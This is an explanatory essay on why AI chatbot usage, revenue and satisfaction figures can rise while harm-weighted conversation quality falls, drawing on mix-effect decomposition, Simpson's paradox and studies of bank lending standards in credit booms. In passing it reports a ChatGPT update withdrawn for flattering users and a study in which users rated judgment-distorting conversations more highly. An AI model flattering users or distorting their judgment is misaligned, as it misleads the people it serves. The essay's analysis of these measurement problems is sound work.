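# Usage Growth and Interaction Quality in Deployed AI Systems

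## What usage figures count and what interaction quality means

Companies that run AI chat products, like other internet companies, describe their growth by how many people use the product, how often they come back, and how much money it brings in. By these measures, the biggest products, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, grew very quickly through 2025 and 2026. But a count of users contains almost no information about how their conversations turned out, so users, messages and revenue could in principle all rise while the average conversation becomes more likely to hurt someone.

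An *interaction* is one conversation with an AI system or one task given to it. *Volume* is how much a system is used, measured in users, messages, conversations or tasks. *Engagement* is how often and for how long people use it, measured, for example, by the share who return the next day. *Composition* is how total use divides among topics, users, session lengths or levels of risk. Two products can have the same volume and engagement but differ in composition if people use one mainly to fix spreadsheets and the other mainly for company.

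### How large the products are

OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item of December 3, 2026 that relays a Bloomberg report. In February the company had announced 900 million weekly users, over 50 million individual subscribers and over 9 million paying business users. The number of paying users therefore grew by roughly 70% if the December figure includes business users, or doubled if it doesn't. Much of the growth in weekly users came in the two months before early November, when ChatGPT gained 200 million, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product.

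Google (2025) reported 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app in its results for the third quarter of 2025. A year later the app had passed 1 billion, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). These figures are not comparable with OpenAI's weekly count, because someone who opens an app once in four weeks is a monthly user for all of that time but a weekly user for only one week of it. The choice of period also matters within one product. IANS's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026) reported in July that Gemini's daily users had tripled in a year, while the monthly count rose by a little over half in the year to October. The two periods overlap only in part, but the difference in growth is large enough to suggest that people who have the app now open it more often.

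Use by software developers grew even faster. In the autumn of 2025, Google's business customers were sending 7 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) directly to its models every minute. Rijo puts the figure at nearly 32 billion a minute for October 2026.

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second and nearly three times as much as a year before, according to press reports collected in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic reported about $17 billion for the same quarter in its filing for a stock market listing, though *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) noted that its growth had slowed and that it had returned to an operating loss. The gap between the two companies is partly due to accounting, because Anthropic includes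 sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

### What each figure leaves out

A user count includes each person once, whether they ask a chatbot about a train ticket or talk to it for thirty hours a week. The count does not change when someone moves from one kind of use to the other.

Message counts do reflect that change, since heavy users send more messages, but they have other gaps. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, the fullest public source on ChatGPT, samples messages from July 2024 to September 2026, only from plans that individuals manage themselves (Free, Go, Plus and Pro). It omits enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. Message counts also rise when the model misunderstands and the user has to ask again. Some counts depend as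 much on the product's design as on how people use it. According to ClawBeat, OpenAI counts a "search" each time a question triggers a web search inside ChatGPT, so the total would rise if the company simply made the model search more often.

Google reported "significantly higher engagement per user" on its *Q4 earnings call*. Higher engagement is often a sign of a better product, because people return to things that help them. But they also return because yesterday's answer failed, or because they have come to rely on the chatbot for decisions they used to make with friends. Session length is even harder to interpret. A long session may mean that a difficult task is going well or that a simple one is going badly, and a person who gets a correct answer in ten seconds and leaves lowers the average.

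The thumbs-up rate, the share of rated answers that users mark as good, seems closer to measuring quality because it records users' judgments. But only some users rate answers, and they usually do so within moments of receiving them. Someone who receives confident, pleasant but wrong advice about a lease has good reason to rate it well before discovering the mistake. People who are affected by the advice but took no part in the conversation can't rate it. OpenAI met a version of this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that had done well with users in tests but turned out to flatter them.

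Annualized revenue, or run-rate, is a company's recent sales scaled up to a year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), the company annualizes usage charges from a rolling 28-day window and subscription charges from one month. Anthropic cautions that the figure is not a forecast and rests on internal data that no outside party has verified. Four times its actual third-quarter revenue would be $68 billion. The run-rate is higher mostly because sales were growing quickly. It rose by $10 billion in October alone, as the Chinese business site 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reported. OpenAI's run-rate of roughly $50 billion at the end of September was also more than four times its quarterly revenue of $10 billion.

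Even a carefully audited revenue figure would be a poor guide to what happens in conversations. A user on a flat subscription who triples her use pays the same as before, while an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) billed by usage brings in more revenue when it repeats steps without making progress. Price changes also affect revenue. Dina relays Bloomberg's view that aggressive price cuts helped OpenAI regain momentum, and if so, use probably grew by more than revenue did. Revenue also weights customers by what they spend. EconoTimes reports that about 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million over twelve months. One of them counts for as much as some 40,000 people paying $20 a month, and if conversations with those 40,000 people got worse, the decline could easily go unnoticed in the revenue figure.

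A few figures on the composition of usage fill some of these gaps. They show changes that a total, such as 1.2 billion users, does not. *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises a breakdown of ChatGPT use that OpenAI published in August 2026. Messages involving images and other media had reached 7.8% of the total after a new image model came out in April. The share of messages sent by users aged 35 and over rose 5 percentage points in a year, and more than 10 points in France and the Czech Republic. An earlier OpenAI post, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), found that people use the product more often over time and for a broader range of tasks.

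OpenAI divides messages into asking, doing and expressing, where "expressing" means that a user shares views or feelings without requesting anything. That category includes both a cheerful remark about the weather and a message from someone in despair. Because the categories do not sort use by risk, the figures for each category are not evidence of harm or its absence.

### Harm-weighted quality

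What these figures lack is a score for each interaction that reflects how much damage it might do. *Harm-weighted quality* is the average of such scores. For each interaction, take the probability *p* that it leads to harm that would not otherwise have happened, and multiply it by the severity *s* of that harm. Then average over all *n* interactions:

average expected harm = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ) / n

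The lower this average, the higher the quality.

Suppose one person asks a chatbot what to use in place of buttermilk, and another asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. In this invented example, the cooking answer is bad one time in 20 and spoils breakfast, a harm with a severity of 1. The medical answer leads to a serious bleed one time in 10,000, with a severity of 10,000. The expected harm is then 0.05 for the buttermilk question and 1 for the ibuprofen question. The cooking conversation has a much higher error rate, but weighting errors by harm makes the medical conversation the worse of the two.

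The reversal depends on the weight. If a serious bleed counts for only 100 spoiled breakfasts, the expected harm of the medical question drops to 0.01 and the cooking question is worse again. Data can, with effort, supply estimates of *p*, but someone still has to choose how many minor annoyances add up to one hospital stay, or how to compare a lost deposit with a damaged marriage. That choice falls first to whoever publishes the measure, which today would usually be the developer, since it holds the conversations. A developer has an obvious interest in weights that favour its own product, so there is a good case for having a regulator or an outside panel that includes clinicians and users set them, or at the very least for publishing the weights and showing whether the trend holds under different ones.

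Harm-weighted quality does not count benefits. A chatbot that persuades many people to see a doctor in time but misleads a few may do a lot of good and still score worse than one that only writes poems. A fall in this measure is a reason to look closely at a product, but does not by itself mean that the product does more harm than good.

The result also depends on what counts as one interaction, and a trend in average harm is meaningful only if that unit stays fixed. If conversations become twice as long while expected harm per message stays the same, expected harm per conversation roughly doubles. The problem is worse for agents, because a single task may now run for hours and change hundreds of files.

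### Three claims about rising harm

People who argue publicly about AI products tend to conflate three claims that require different evidence. The table illustrates each claim with invented numbers, starting from a year with 1 million conversations and an average expected harm of 0.10 per conversation, for a total expected harm of 100,000.

| Claim | Conversations | Average harm | Total harm | Return rate and ratings |
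|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm rises because use rises | 2 million | 0.10 | 200,000 | Steady |
| Average harm rises | 1 million | 0.15 | 150,000 | Fall |
| Average harm rises and the usual figures hide it | 2 million | 0.15 | 300,000 | Steady or better |

Growth in usage alone can increase total harm. ChatGPT's weekly users increased by about a third between February and December 2026, so if nothing else had changed, we would expect about a third more bad outcomes, and more news stories about them. That increase matters to the people harmed and to the services that look after them, but it isn't evidence that the typical conversation got worse. Testing that requires the rate of bad outcomes at both dates, with the same kind of interaction in the denominator.

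A rise in average harm can also be visible. When users notice a model's wrong answers straight away, they complain, mark the answers down or leave, and a company watching its dashboard will find out within days. The most important claim for monitoring is the one in the last row, that average harm rises while user numbers, return rates and revenue still look healthy. This claim is hard to establish because it requires evidence both that the average rose and that the rise did not show up in the usual figures. It is most plausible where the harm arrives late or falls on somebody outside the conversation, and where the user enjoys what causes it.

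Lending has long had this problem. A loan counts as growth on the day the bank makes it, but its quality shows only when the borrower repays or fails to. In the meantime, a bank that has relaxed its checks on borrowers can look more successful than a careful competitor. Economists who study credit booms have therefore searched for *leading indicators*, measures that move before the losses become visible, such as the share of new loans going to risky borrowers. The default rate is a lagging indicator because it rises only after the bad loans have been made. For an AI product, lawsuits and hospital reports would be lagging indicators, and a rising share of risky conversations might be a leading one, though no one has yet established that what holds for loans also holds for conversations.

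## How average quality can fall while every total rises

A hospital can get better at every operation and still have a higher death rate if it starts to take harder cases. Similarly, a model can become safer at every kind of task while its average conversation becomes more harmful, because people increasingly use it for the tasks it most often gets wrong.

To put this into a formula, sort all interactions into risk classes, groups with a similar rate of harm, such as programming or personal advice. Let N be the number of interactions and sₖ the share of them in class k (a share here, not the severity that s stood for earlier). Let hₖ be the fraction of interactions in that class that do harm, counting every harm equally for now. Adding up over all classes,

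average harm = Σ sₖhₖ

total harm = N × Σ sₖhₖ

If every class of use grows at the same rate, average harm does not change, because each class keeps the same share of use. But growth is rarely even. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study of the consumer product up to July 2025, found that work-related messages grew steadily but non-work messages grew faster, rising from 53% to more than 70% of use. That is a large shift, but "non-work" is not a risk class, since it includes both requests for recipes and questions about divorce.

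A change in the average between two dates splits exactly into two parts:

mix effect = Σ (change in sₖ × mean hₖ)

rate effect = Σ (mean sₖ × change in hₖ)

Each mean is the average of the values before and after. The mix effect is the part of the change that comes from shifting shares, and the rate effect is the part that comes from the classes becoming safer or more dangerous.

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published this decomposition in 1955. Demographers wanted to know, for example, how much of the gap between two populations' death rates came from one population being older. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, unaware of Kitagawa's paper, each published a regression method that served the same purpose for wage gaps. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) showed in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that the two methods give identical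 results if the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are all categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. Data on whether a conversation did harm and what it was about would meet the first two conditions. They also point out that Kitagawa's method needs only shares and rates, not individual records. An AI company could therefore publish everything an outsider needs for the calculation without releasing any conversations.

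### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has three classes of use, and that over two years its use triples while the model becomes a fifth safer in every class. All the numbers are invented, though the 8% for personal advice resembles the rate that *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. That rate measures the potential to distort a user's beliefs, judgments or actions, not actual harm.

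| | Technical | Everyday | Personal advice | All use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share before | 50% | 40% | 10% | 100% |
| Share after | 30% | 45% | 25% | 100% |
| Harm rate before | 0.5% | 1% | 8% | 1.45% |
| Harm rate after | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.4% | 2.08% |
| Interactions before (millions) | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| Interactions after (millions) | 90 | 135 | 75 | 300 |
| Harmful interactions before (millions) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.45 |
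| Harmful interactions after (millions) | 0.36 | 1.08 | 4.80 | 6.24 |
| Mix effect (percentage points) | −0.09 | +0.045 | +1.08 | +1.035 |
| Rate effect (percentage points) | −0.04 | −0.085 | −0.28 | −0.405 |

Average harm rises by 0.63 percentage points, from 1.45% to 2.08%. The safer model lowers it by 0.405 points, but the shift in use raises it by 1.035. Personal advice alone adds 1.08 points, because its share of use rises by 15 points and its mean harm rate is 7.2%. The shifts in the other two classes together subtract 0.045. Every class still grows in absolute terms, and even technical use rises by 80%.

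Harmful interactions more than quadruple, from 1.45 million to 6.24 million. If use had tripled with no change in shares or rates, the total would have been 4.35 million. The model would have had to become about 44% safer in every class to keep the average at 1.45% despite the new mix, and about 81% safer to keep the total from rising.

Now suppose that 70% of technical users, 75% of everyday users and 88% of people seeking personal advice are satisfied with their conversations, and that these figures stay the same. Overall satisfaction still rises from 73.8% to 76.75%, because a larger share of conversations are about personal advice, where satisfaction is highest. It would rise even if satisfaction fell by two points in every class. The assumption that the riskiest class is also the best liked is plausible, since Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations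 with more potential to distort their judgment.

In this example, quality has improved by a fifth for someone who asks the same question as two years ago. An engineer who wants to know whether the model is getting better should hold the conversation shares at their old values, which gives an average of 1.16%, down from 1.45%. Demographers call this standardization. Anyone planning crisis services or deciding how much testing the product needs should use 2.08%, the average for the actual mix of conversations, because that is the mix in which people are harmed. A company that published only the standardized figure would describe its model accurately but omit most of what had happened to its users.

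The split also depends somewhat on the weights. The mix effect is +1.15 points if the shift in shares is valued at the old harm rates and +0.92 if it is valued at the new ones. The formula's +1.035 is halfway between. Kitagawa also offered a three-part version, which here gives a mix effect of +1.15, a rate effect of −0.29 and an interaction of −0.23. The interaction is negative because personal advice grew and became safer at the same time. The mix effect is positive in all of these versions, but in other cases its sign could depend on the weights. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that the choice of reference group in the Oaxaca–Blinder method can reverse the conclusion. That would happen here if personal advice went from being the most dangerous class to being the safest, because growth in its share would then raise average harm at the old rates and lower it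 at the new ones. Anyone who publishes a mix effect should say which weights it uses.

### Simpson's paradox

The example is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. *Visualizing Statistical Mix Effects and Simpson's Paradox* (Armstrong and Wattenberg, 2014) describes a case in American wages. Between 2000 and 2013, the median weekly wage rose by 0.9% after inflation, but it fell by 1.2% for people with at least a bachelor's degree and by 4.7% to 7.9% in the other education groups. The overall median rose because the number of employed graduates, who earn more, had grown by a third.

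Armstrong and Wattenberg argue that less dramatic mix effects may be more dangerous than reversals, because nothing looks strange enough to make anyone investigate. An AI company whose average harm fell by 5% would probably announce progress. It might never notice that every class of use had become 20% safer and that a shift towards risky uses had cancelled most of the gain.

An average always lies between its lowest and highest components, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains. Average harm therefore cannot rise if the most dangerous class after the change is safer than the safest class before it. In the example, personal advice would have to fall below 0.5% to rule out a reversal, and it is at 6.4%. The encyclopedia also cites simulations in which reversals occur in at most about 3% of randomly generated cases. But AI use is not random in this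 sense, and a reversal is much more likely if the risky classes grow fastest, as they do in the example.

It also matters why the shares moved. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proved that an action which makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely overall, provided the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. An update to an AI product may well change them. Suppose an update makes a chatbot warmer and somewhat safer at personal advice, and as a result many more people ask it about their marriages. If this shift raises average harm, a company that calls the rise "only a mix effect" has the arithmetic right, but the update still caused the rise.

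### Severity weights

So far, every harm has counted equally, whether it is a faulty spreadsheet or the end of a marriage. If each class has a weight wₖ for how serious its typical harm is, the average becomes Σ sₖhₖwₖ. The table applies three sets of weights to the same example.

| Weights (technical, everyday, personal) | Before, per 100 interactions | After, per 100 interactions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
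| 1, 1, 1 | 1.45 | 2.08 | +43% |
| 1, 1, 10 | 8.65 | 16.48 | +91% |
| 10, 1, 1 | 3.70 | 3.16 | −15% |

If harm from personal advice is ten times as serious as other harm, average harm nearly doubles. If technical harm is ten times as serious, average harm falls, because technical use is now a smaller share of all use. The average starts to fall when technical harm is weighted at a little under six times other harm. A higher weight could be reasonable, because a security hole in a hospital's software may hurt far more people than bad dating advice, even though most coding errors only waste a few hours of someone's time. Total harm rises under all three sets of weights because the number of interactions has tripled.

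The severity of harm can also change within a class. In the example, the harm rate for personal advice drops from 8% to 6.4%, but if the remaining harms are on average 25% more serious, expected harm per conversation is unchanged. A yes-or-no measure would still show an improvement. Sharma and colleagues avoid part of this problem by grading conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, which shows whether severe cases are growing faster than mild ones.

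### Rates per user and per message

The choice of denominator can matter as much as the weights. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates per user and per message. It estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% and 0.03%. For suicidal thoughts or plans, they are 0.15% and 0.05%, but the message figure includes implicit signs while the user figure includes only explicit ones. These rates describe the state users appear to be in rather than harm, since a message from a suicidal user counts the same whether ChatGPT answers it well or badly.

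The two kinds of rate are linked by how much people write:

rate per message = rate per user × (flagged messages per affected user ÷ messages per user)

OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania imply that an affected user sent one flagged message for every seven messages an average user sent. This ratio is only approximate because the percentages behind it are small and rounded.

The share of users who send worrying messages and the share of messages that are worrying can move in opposite directions. Suppose a million users each send 20 messages a week, and 1,500 of them send five worrying messages each. That is 0.15% of users and 0.0375% of messages. A year later, the same number of users send 40 messages each, and 2,000 of them send five worrying ones. The rate per user has risen by a third, to 0.2%, while the rate per message has fallen by a third, to 0.025%. More people are in trouble,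 but ordinary messages have increased faster than worrying ones. The rate per user can also fall while the rate per message rises, if fewer people send more worrying messages each. If 1,000 users had sent 15 worrying messages each in the first year, the rate per user would have been lower, at 0.1%, and the rate per message twice as high, at 0.075%.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that cohorts (users who joined in the same period) become more active over time. This can also raise the rate per user, meaning the share of users with at least one message that shows a problem, even if the typical message stays the same. If every message had an independent 0.01% chance of showing a problem, someone who sent 20 messages a week would have about a 0.2% chance of sending at least one such message that week, and someone who sent 40 would have about a 0.4% chance. Because people send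 more messages in a month than in a week, a weekly rate per user is not comparable with a monthly one, even for the same people.

Rare events are also hard to count, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures significantly. If a classifier, the program that sorts the messages, wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, its mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.01%, as high as OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. A company that replaces its classifier between two years may therefore find a rate effect caused only by the new classifier. Scoring a sample from both years with the same classifier would remove most of this problem, but the newest rates would still look too low if some harm takes months to appear.

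### The choice of classes

In the example, every class became safer, but that result depends on how the classes are defined. If everyday use and personal advice are merged into one "non-technical" class, without changing any of the conversations, the merged class's harm rate rises from 2.4% in the earlier period to 2.8% in the later one, and the rate effect becomes positive.

Splitting a class can have the same result. Suppose personal advice consists of routine questions, such as what to write in a birthday card, and serious ones, such as whether to leave a violent partner. At first the two are equally common and have harm rates of 2% and 14%, which average to 8%. Later, routine questions make up four fifths of the class, and the rates have risen to 3% and 20%. The average for personal advice has fallen to 6.4%, as in the original example, even though the model has become worse at both kinds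 of question.

| Classes | Mix effect | Rate effect | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, everyday, personal | +1.035 | −0.405 | +0.63 |
| Technical, non-technical | +0.43 | +0.20 | +0.63 |
| Technical, everyday, routine personal, serious personal | +0.33 | +0.30 | +0.63 |

The total change is the same in every row because the choice of classes affects only how that change is split between composition and rate effects. With a single class for all use, the whole 0.63 points would be a rate effect. Labor economists also have to choose classes. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applies Kitagawa's method to the AI exposure of jobs in demand. Its composition effect covers only shifts between combinations of occupation, industry and seniority, and changes within a combination are counted separately.

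Finer classes are not always better. When classes are very small, each rate is based on only a handful of harmful conversations and varies by chance. Some ways of dividing the data also hide the effect an analyst is looking for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of birth control pills, which can promote blood clots directly but also prevent pregnancy, itself a cause of clots. Comparing pregnant women only with other pregnant women would miss part of the pill's overall effect, because it leaves out the clots avoided by preventing pregnancy. Recognizing this mistake requires knowledge of what causes what, which can't be found in the statistics alone.

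Session length poses the same problem for a chatbot. Suppose an update encourages people to keep talking, and long sessions do more harm than short ones. If the analyst classifies sessions by length, the added harm appears as a mix effect, and the update can look harmless or even beneficial within each class. Classifying sessions by what the user came for is safer, but a product can change that too. The analyst should at least fix the classes before looking at the results, because a company that tries enough ways to divide the data could probably find one in which its model had improved.

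## How loan growth and lending standards moved in credit booms

A bank's lending can grow because the bank has found more good borrowers or because it has stopped rejecting bad ones. Economists have tried for decades to distinguish these causes, and their results only partly support the common view that fast growth means reckless lending.

### Supply, demand and better borrowers

In *Does Faster Loan Growth Lead to Higher Loan Losses?* (1999), William Keeton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, argued that faster growth leads to higher losses only if it comes from a shift in supply, meaning that banks have become more willing to lend. He wrote that this might happen because banks grow too optimistic late in an expansion, compete harder for customers, want to show good short-term profits, or have more capital after some good years. To lend more, they cut interest rates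 and relax their underwriting, the checks on whether a borrower can repay. For instance, they ask for less collateral or accept people with weaker credit histories, and some of these extra borrowers later default.

But lending can also grow because borrowers want more credit, which Keeton called a demand shift. In the autumn of 1998, a crisis in the capital markets made it expensive for companies to issue bonds, so many borrowed from banks instead. Bank lending stayed strong even though banks were abruptly tightening their standards. A bank with more applicants than it wants can choose the safest, and its losses should then fall. In a third case, which Keeton called a productivity shift, cheaper oil or better technology makes companies' investments more profitable. Companies then borrow more and are also more likely to repay, so a bank can relax its standards somewhat and still lose less.

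| Why lending grows | Standards | Later losses | Likely order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks are more willing to lend (supply) | Looser | Higher | Standards, growth, losses |
| Borrowers want more credit (demand) | Tighter | Lower | Growth, standards, losses |
| Borrowers' investments pay better (productivity) | Either | Lower | Losses last, the rest unclear |

Keeton first tested whether standards changed before lending did, using the Federal Reserve's quarterly survey of senior loan officers at about 60 large banks. From 1967 to 1983, and again from 1990, the survey included a question about changes in standards. In both periods, tighter standards predicted slower loan growth. Unexpected changes in standards explained 87% of the unpredicted variation in loan growth over two years in 1990–98, but only 40% in 1967–83. In the earlier period, faster loan growth also predicted tighter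 standards, which suggests that demand caused part of that growth. Even the 1990s pattern is ambiguous, because a productivity shift could have led banks to relax their standards and lend more without increasing losses.

In his other test, he measured losses directly, using quarterly data on business loans in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1982 to 1996. He counted a loan as delinquent if it was at least 90 days overdue or had stopped accruing interest, and he controlled for local earnings. When lending in a state rose 1% more than past data predicted, the delinquency rate at first fell by 1%, because the new loans enlarged the total before any of them had time to go bad. After two years the rate was back where it started, and after five it peaked at about 1.8% above that level. These are percentages of the rate itself, so if 4% of loans were initially delinquent, an unexpected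 10% jump in lending would first lower the rate to about 3.6% and eventually raise it to about 4.7%.

Keeton concluded that the evidence gave "limited support" to the view that faster loan growth leads to higher losses. The state data are the stronger part of that evidence, but they contain no information about lending standards. He inferred a shift in loan supply because, in his model, only such a shift makes losses rise after growth. An oil or property boom that later collapsed might produce the same pattern even if no bank had changed its standards, and controlling for local earnings would only partly correct for that.

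### Banks that outgrow their peers or their own past

Data on individual banks allow comparisons between lenders in the same national economy. In *Loan Growth and Riskiness of Banks*, Foos, Norden and Weber (2010) studied more than 16,000 banks in 16 countries between 1997 and 2007. They measured each bank's abnormal growth by subtracting the loan growth of all banks in its country from its own. This removes the effect of a boom that raises lending at every bank, but not the effect of a surge in demand in one bank's region. Banks with high abnormal growth set aside more money for loan losses over the next three years. Their capital ratios fell, and so did their interest income relative to their lending, so they do not seem to have charged enough for the extra risk.

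*The Winner's Curse* (Kick, Pausch and Ruprecht, 2015) reached a different conclusion about fast growth. It found that German banks that grew faster had lower write-offs over the next two years. The study used confidential supervisory data on up to 2,361 banks from 1999 to 2013, when Germany had no national credit boom. On average, these banks wrote off 0.46% of their domestic loans each year. Even banks whose growth was more than two standard deviations above the average for their type had lower write-offs the year after.

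Only growth above a bank's own long-run trend predicted higher losses. A bank that was 5% above its trend wrote off about 0.12 percentage points more of its loans one year later, 0.08 points more after two years and 0.10 points more after three. These differences are large compared with average write-offs of 0.46%. Such banks were also more likely to fail or need rescuing. The effect was much weaker when Kick and colleagues looked at each bank's three largest loan portfolios separately, and for savings banks it had the opposite sign in the first year.

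These results have two limitations. First, Kick and colleagues looked only three years ahead, while in Keeton's data the delinquency rate took two years just to return to its starting point. Some of the apparent safety of fast-growing German banks may therefore come from new loans diluting the loss rate. The estimates are consistent with this, since the link between ordinary growth and write-offs was negative after one and two years but slightly positive after three. Second, the method for estimating a bank's trend uses data from later years. If a bank shrinks after heavy losses, its estimated trend bends downward, and the growth that preceded the losses looks more excessive than it would have at the time.

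### Subprime mortgages in the United States

The American mortgage boom of the 2000s allows a more direct test, because US law requires most mortgage lenders in metropolitan areas to report rejected applications as well as loans. In *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009) used data on more than 50 million applications from 2000 to 2006 in 387 metropolitan areas. They separated prime lenders from those that specialised in subprime mortgages, which go to people with weak or short credit histories. Over those years, subprime loans rose from 9% to 20% of all new mortgages.

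The two measures of lending standards are the share of applications that lenders denied and the size of loans relative to borrowers' incomes. The statistical model removes fixed differences between areas and nationwide changes, and it adjusts for local incomes, unemployment, house prices and the number of competing lenders. It therefore shows whether standards loosened more in some places than in others, not how far they loosened nationally.

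Subprime lenders denied a smaller share of applications where the number of applications grew faster, and they also made larger loans relative to income. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues call the effect on denials substantial. They estimate that a rise of one standard deviation in applications lowered the denial rate by 4 percentage points, from an average of 50%. But a rise of that size means about three and a half times as many applications, because the standard deviation mostly reflects the difference between big and small cities. By the same estimate, a doubling of applications would lower the denial rate by about 2 points. The figure would be closer to 5 points in areas with more applications than the median, and there was no significant relationship in areas where applications were falling.

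Subprime delinquencies rose more sharply from 2004 to 2006 in areas where lending had grown faster between 2000 and 2004. An earlier draft, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2008), found that the link between growth and looser standards strengthened over the period and was stronger when the Federal Reserve's interest rate was low.

Competition seems to have made lenders less strict. When new lenders' share of subprime applications in an area was 10 percentage points higher, existing lenders' denial rate was about 1.5 points lower. The new lenders could raise money slightly more cheaply, at 2.7% of liabilities compared with 2.9%, and Dell'Ariccia and colleagues believe that existing lenders lowered their standards to compete.

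Securitization, which means pooling loans and selling shares in the pool to investors, was also associated with lower denial rates. A lender that sells a mortgage within months has less reason to care whether the borrower can repay it in year three. Where the share of loans sold within a year was 10 percentage points higher, subprime denial rates were about 1.2 points lower before 2004 and 2.3 points lower from 2004 on. The link between applications and denials remained after Dell'Ariccia and colleagues accounted for these sales.

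Anyone who watched only the overall denial rate could have missed much of this. Subprime lenders rejected half of their applicants and prime lenders only 18%, so the growth of subprime lending pushed the overall rate up even where subprime lenders were becoming less strict. This mix effect, described in the previous section, would have made standards appear tighter than they were.

Looser standards may have caused the growth in applications, because people are more likely to apply when they hear that lenders are approving more loans. To check, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues estimated how many subprime applications an area should have had from the number and incomes of people moving there, on the assumption that few people choose a city for its denial rates. Growth in applications was still associated with lower denial rates. Looser lending could also have raised house prices. Another economist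 had found that prices rise faster in areas with many evangelical Christians when the "Rapture Index", a tally of supposed signs of the end times, goes up. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues used this pattern to isolate price changes unrelated to lending, and the results again held.

The lack of credit scores in the application records is a bigger gap. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues adjusted for applicants' income, race and sex, among other things, but applicants in boom areas may have had better credit than these characteristics suggest. Delinquencies later rose in those areas, which makes this less likely, though falling house prices could also have contributed to the rise.

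The result fits poorly with Keeton's distinction between demand and supply. The number of applications is closer to a measure of demand than of supply, and in his model banks tighten their standards when demand rises. Prime lenders denied more applications where applications grew, although this relationship disappeared after adjusting for applicants' characteristics. Subprime lenders denied fewer. The difference may arise because a boom changes who applies as well as how many people apply.

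### Why lenders relax their standards

Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez had proposed such an explanation in 2006. In their theory, each bank knows its own past customers but not those of its rivals. When a stranger applies for a loan, the bank can't tell whether she is new to borrowing or was turned down by a bank that knows her. If many strangers have been turned down elsewhere, checking them all carefully is worth the cost. In a boom, most strangers are new to every bank, so the average applicant is a better risk, and careful checks may catch too few bad borrowers to justify their cost.

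An invented example, simpler than their model, shows how this works. Suppose 80% of applicants who are new to all lenders would repay, but none of those another bank has rejected would. A good loan earns the bank $12,000, a bad one loses $10,000, and a check that identifies every bad borrower costs $4,000 per applicant.

| | Normal times | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants new to all lenders | 50 | 250 |
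| Applicants rejected elsewhere | 50 | 50 |
| Would repay | 40 | 200 |
| Would default | 60 | 100 |
| Profit if the bank checks everyone | $80,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Profit if the bank checks no one | −$120,000 | $1,400,000 |

In the boom, the bank earns more if it stops checking applicants. It then makes 100 bad loans, up from none in normal times. Bad borrowers have fallen from 60% of its applicants to a third, but they have risen from zero to a third of the people it lends to. Not checking is sensible as long as a bad loan costs $10,000. If house prices fall and that cost triples, the bank's $1.4 million profit becomes a $600,000 loss.

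In Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's model, dropping the checks is even the best outcome for banks and borrowers combined, but it makes the banking system more fragile, which may harm people who had no part in the loans. The theory may also explain why prime lenders behaved differently. Any lender can look up a prime applicant's credit history, which makes it easier to recognise someone another bank has rejected.

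Kick and colleagues borrow another explanation, the winner's curse, from auction theory. When companies bid for an oil field and nobody knows how much oil it holds, the winner tends to be the one that most overestimated the amount. Banks likewise have to estimate how risky borrowers are in general, and those that underestimate the risk see more good opportunities and lend more.

Suppose that 5% of borrowers will default, and that three banks estimate the rate at 3%, 5% and 7%. Their estimates are correct on average. But if the first bank lends $60 million, the second $30 million and the third $10 million, the average weighted by lending is 4%. Losses will be a quarter higher than the banks as a group expected, and two thirds higher than the largest lender expected. This can happen without any bank lowering its standards over time, because the bank that does most of the lending was too optimistic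 from the start.

A bank that understands the curse could guard against it. If it notices that it is lending far more than its rivals, it could take this as a sign that its estimate of risk is too low and lend less, just as an experienced bidder lowers her bid. Kick and colleagues reply that if all banks correct their estimates this way, the most optimistic bank will still lend the most. That is true, but a large enough correction would stop it from lending too much. The explanation therefore seems to require that banks are somewhat overconfident or can't see what their rivals are doing. It is also inferred from write-offs, because the German data don't show what banks believed about risk.

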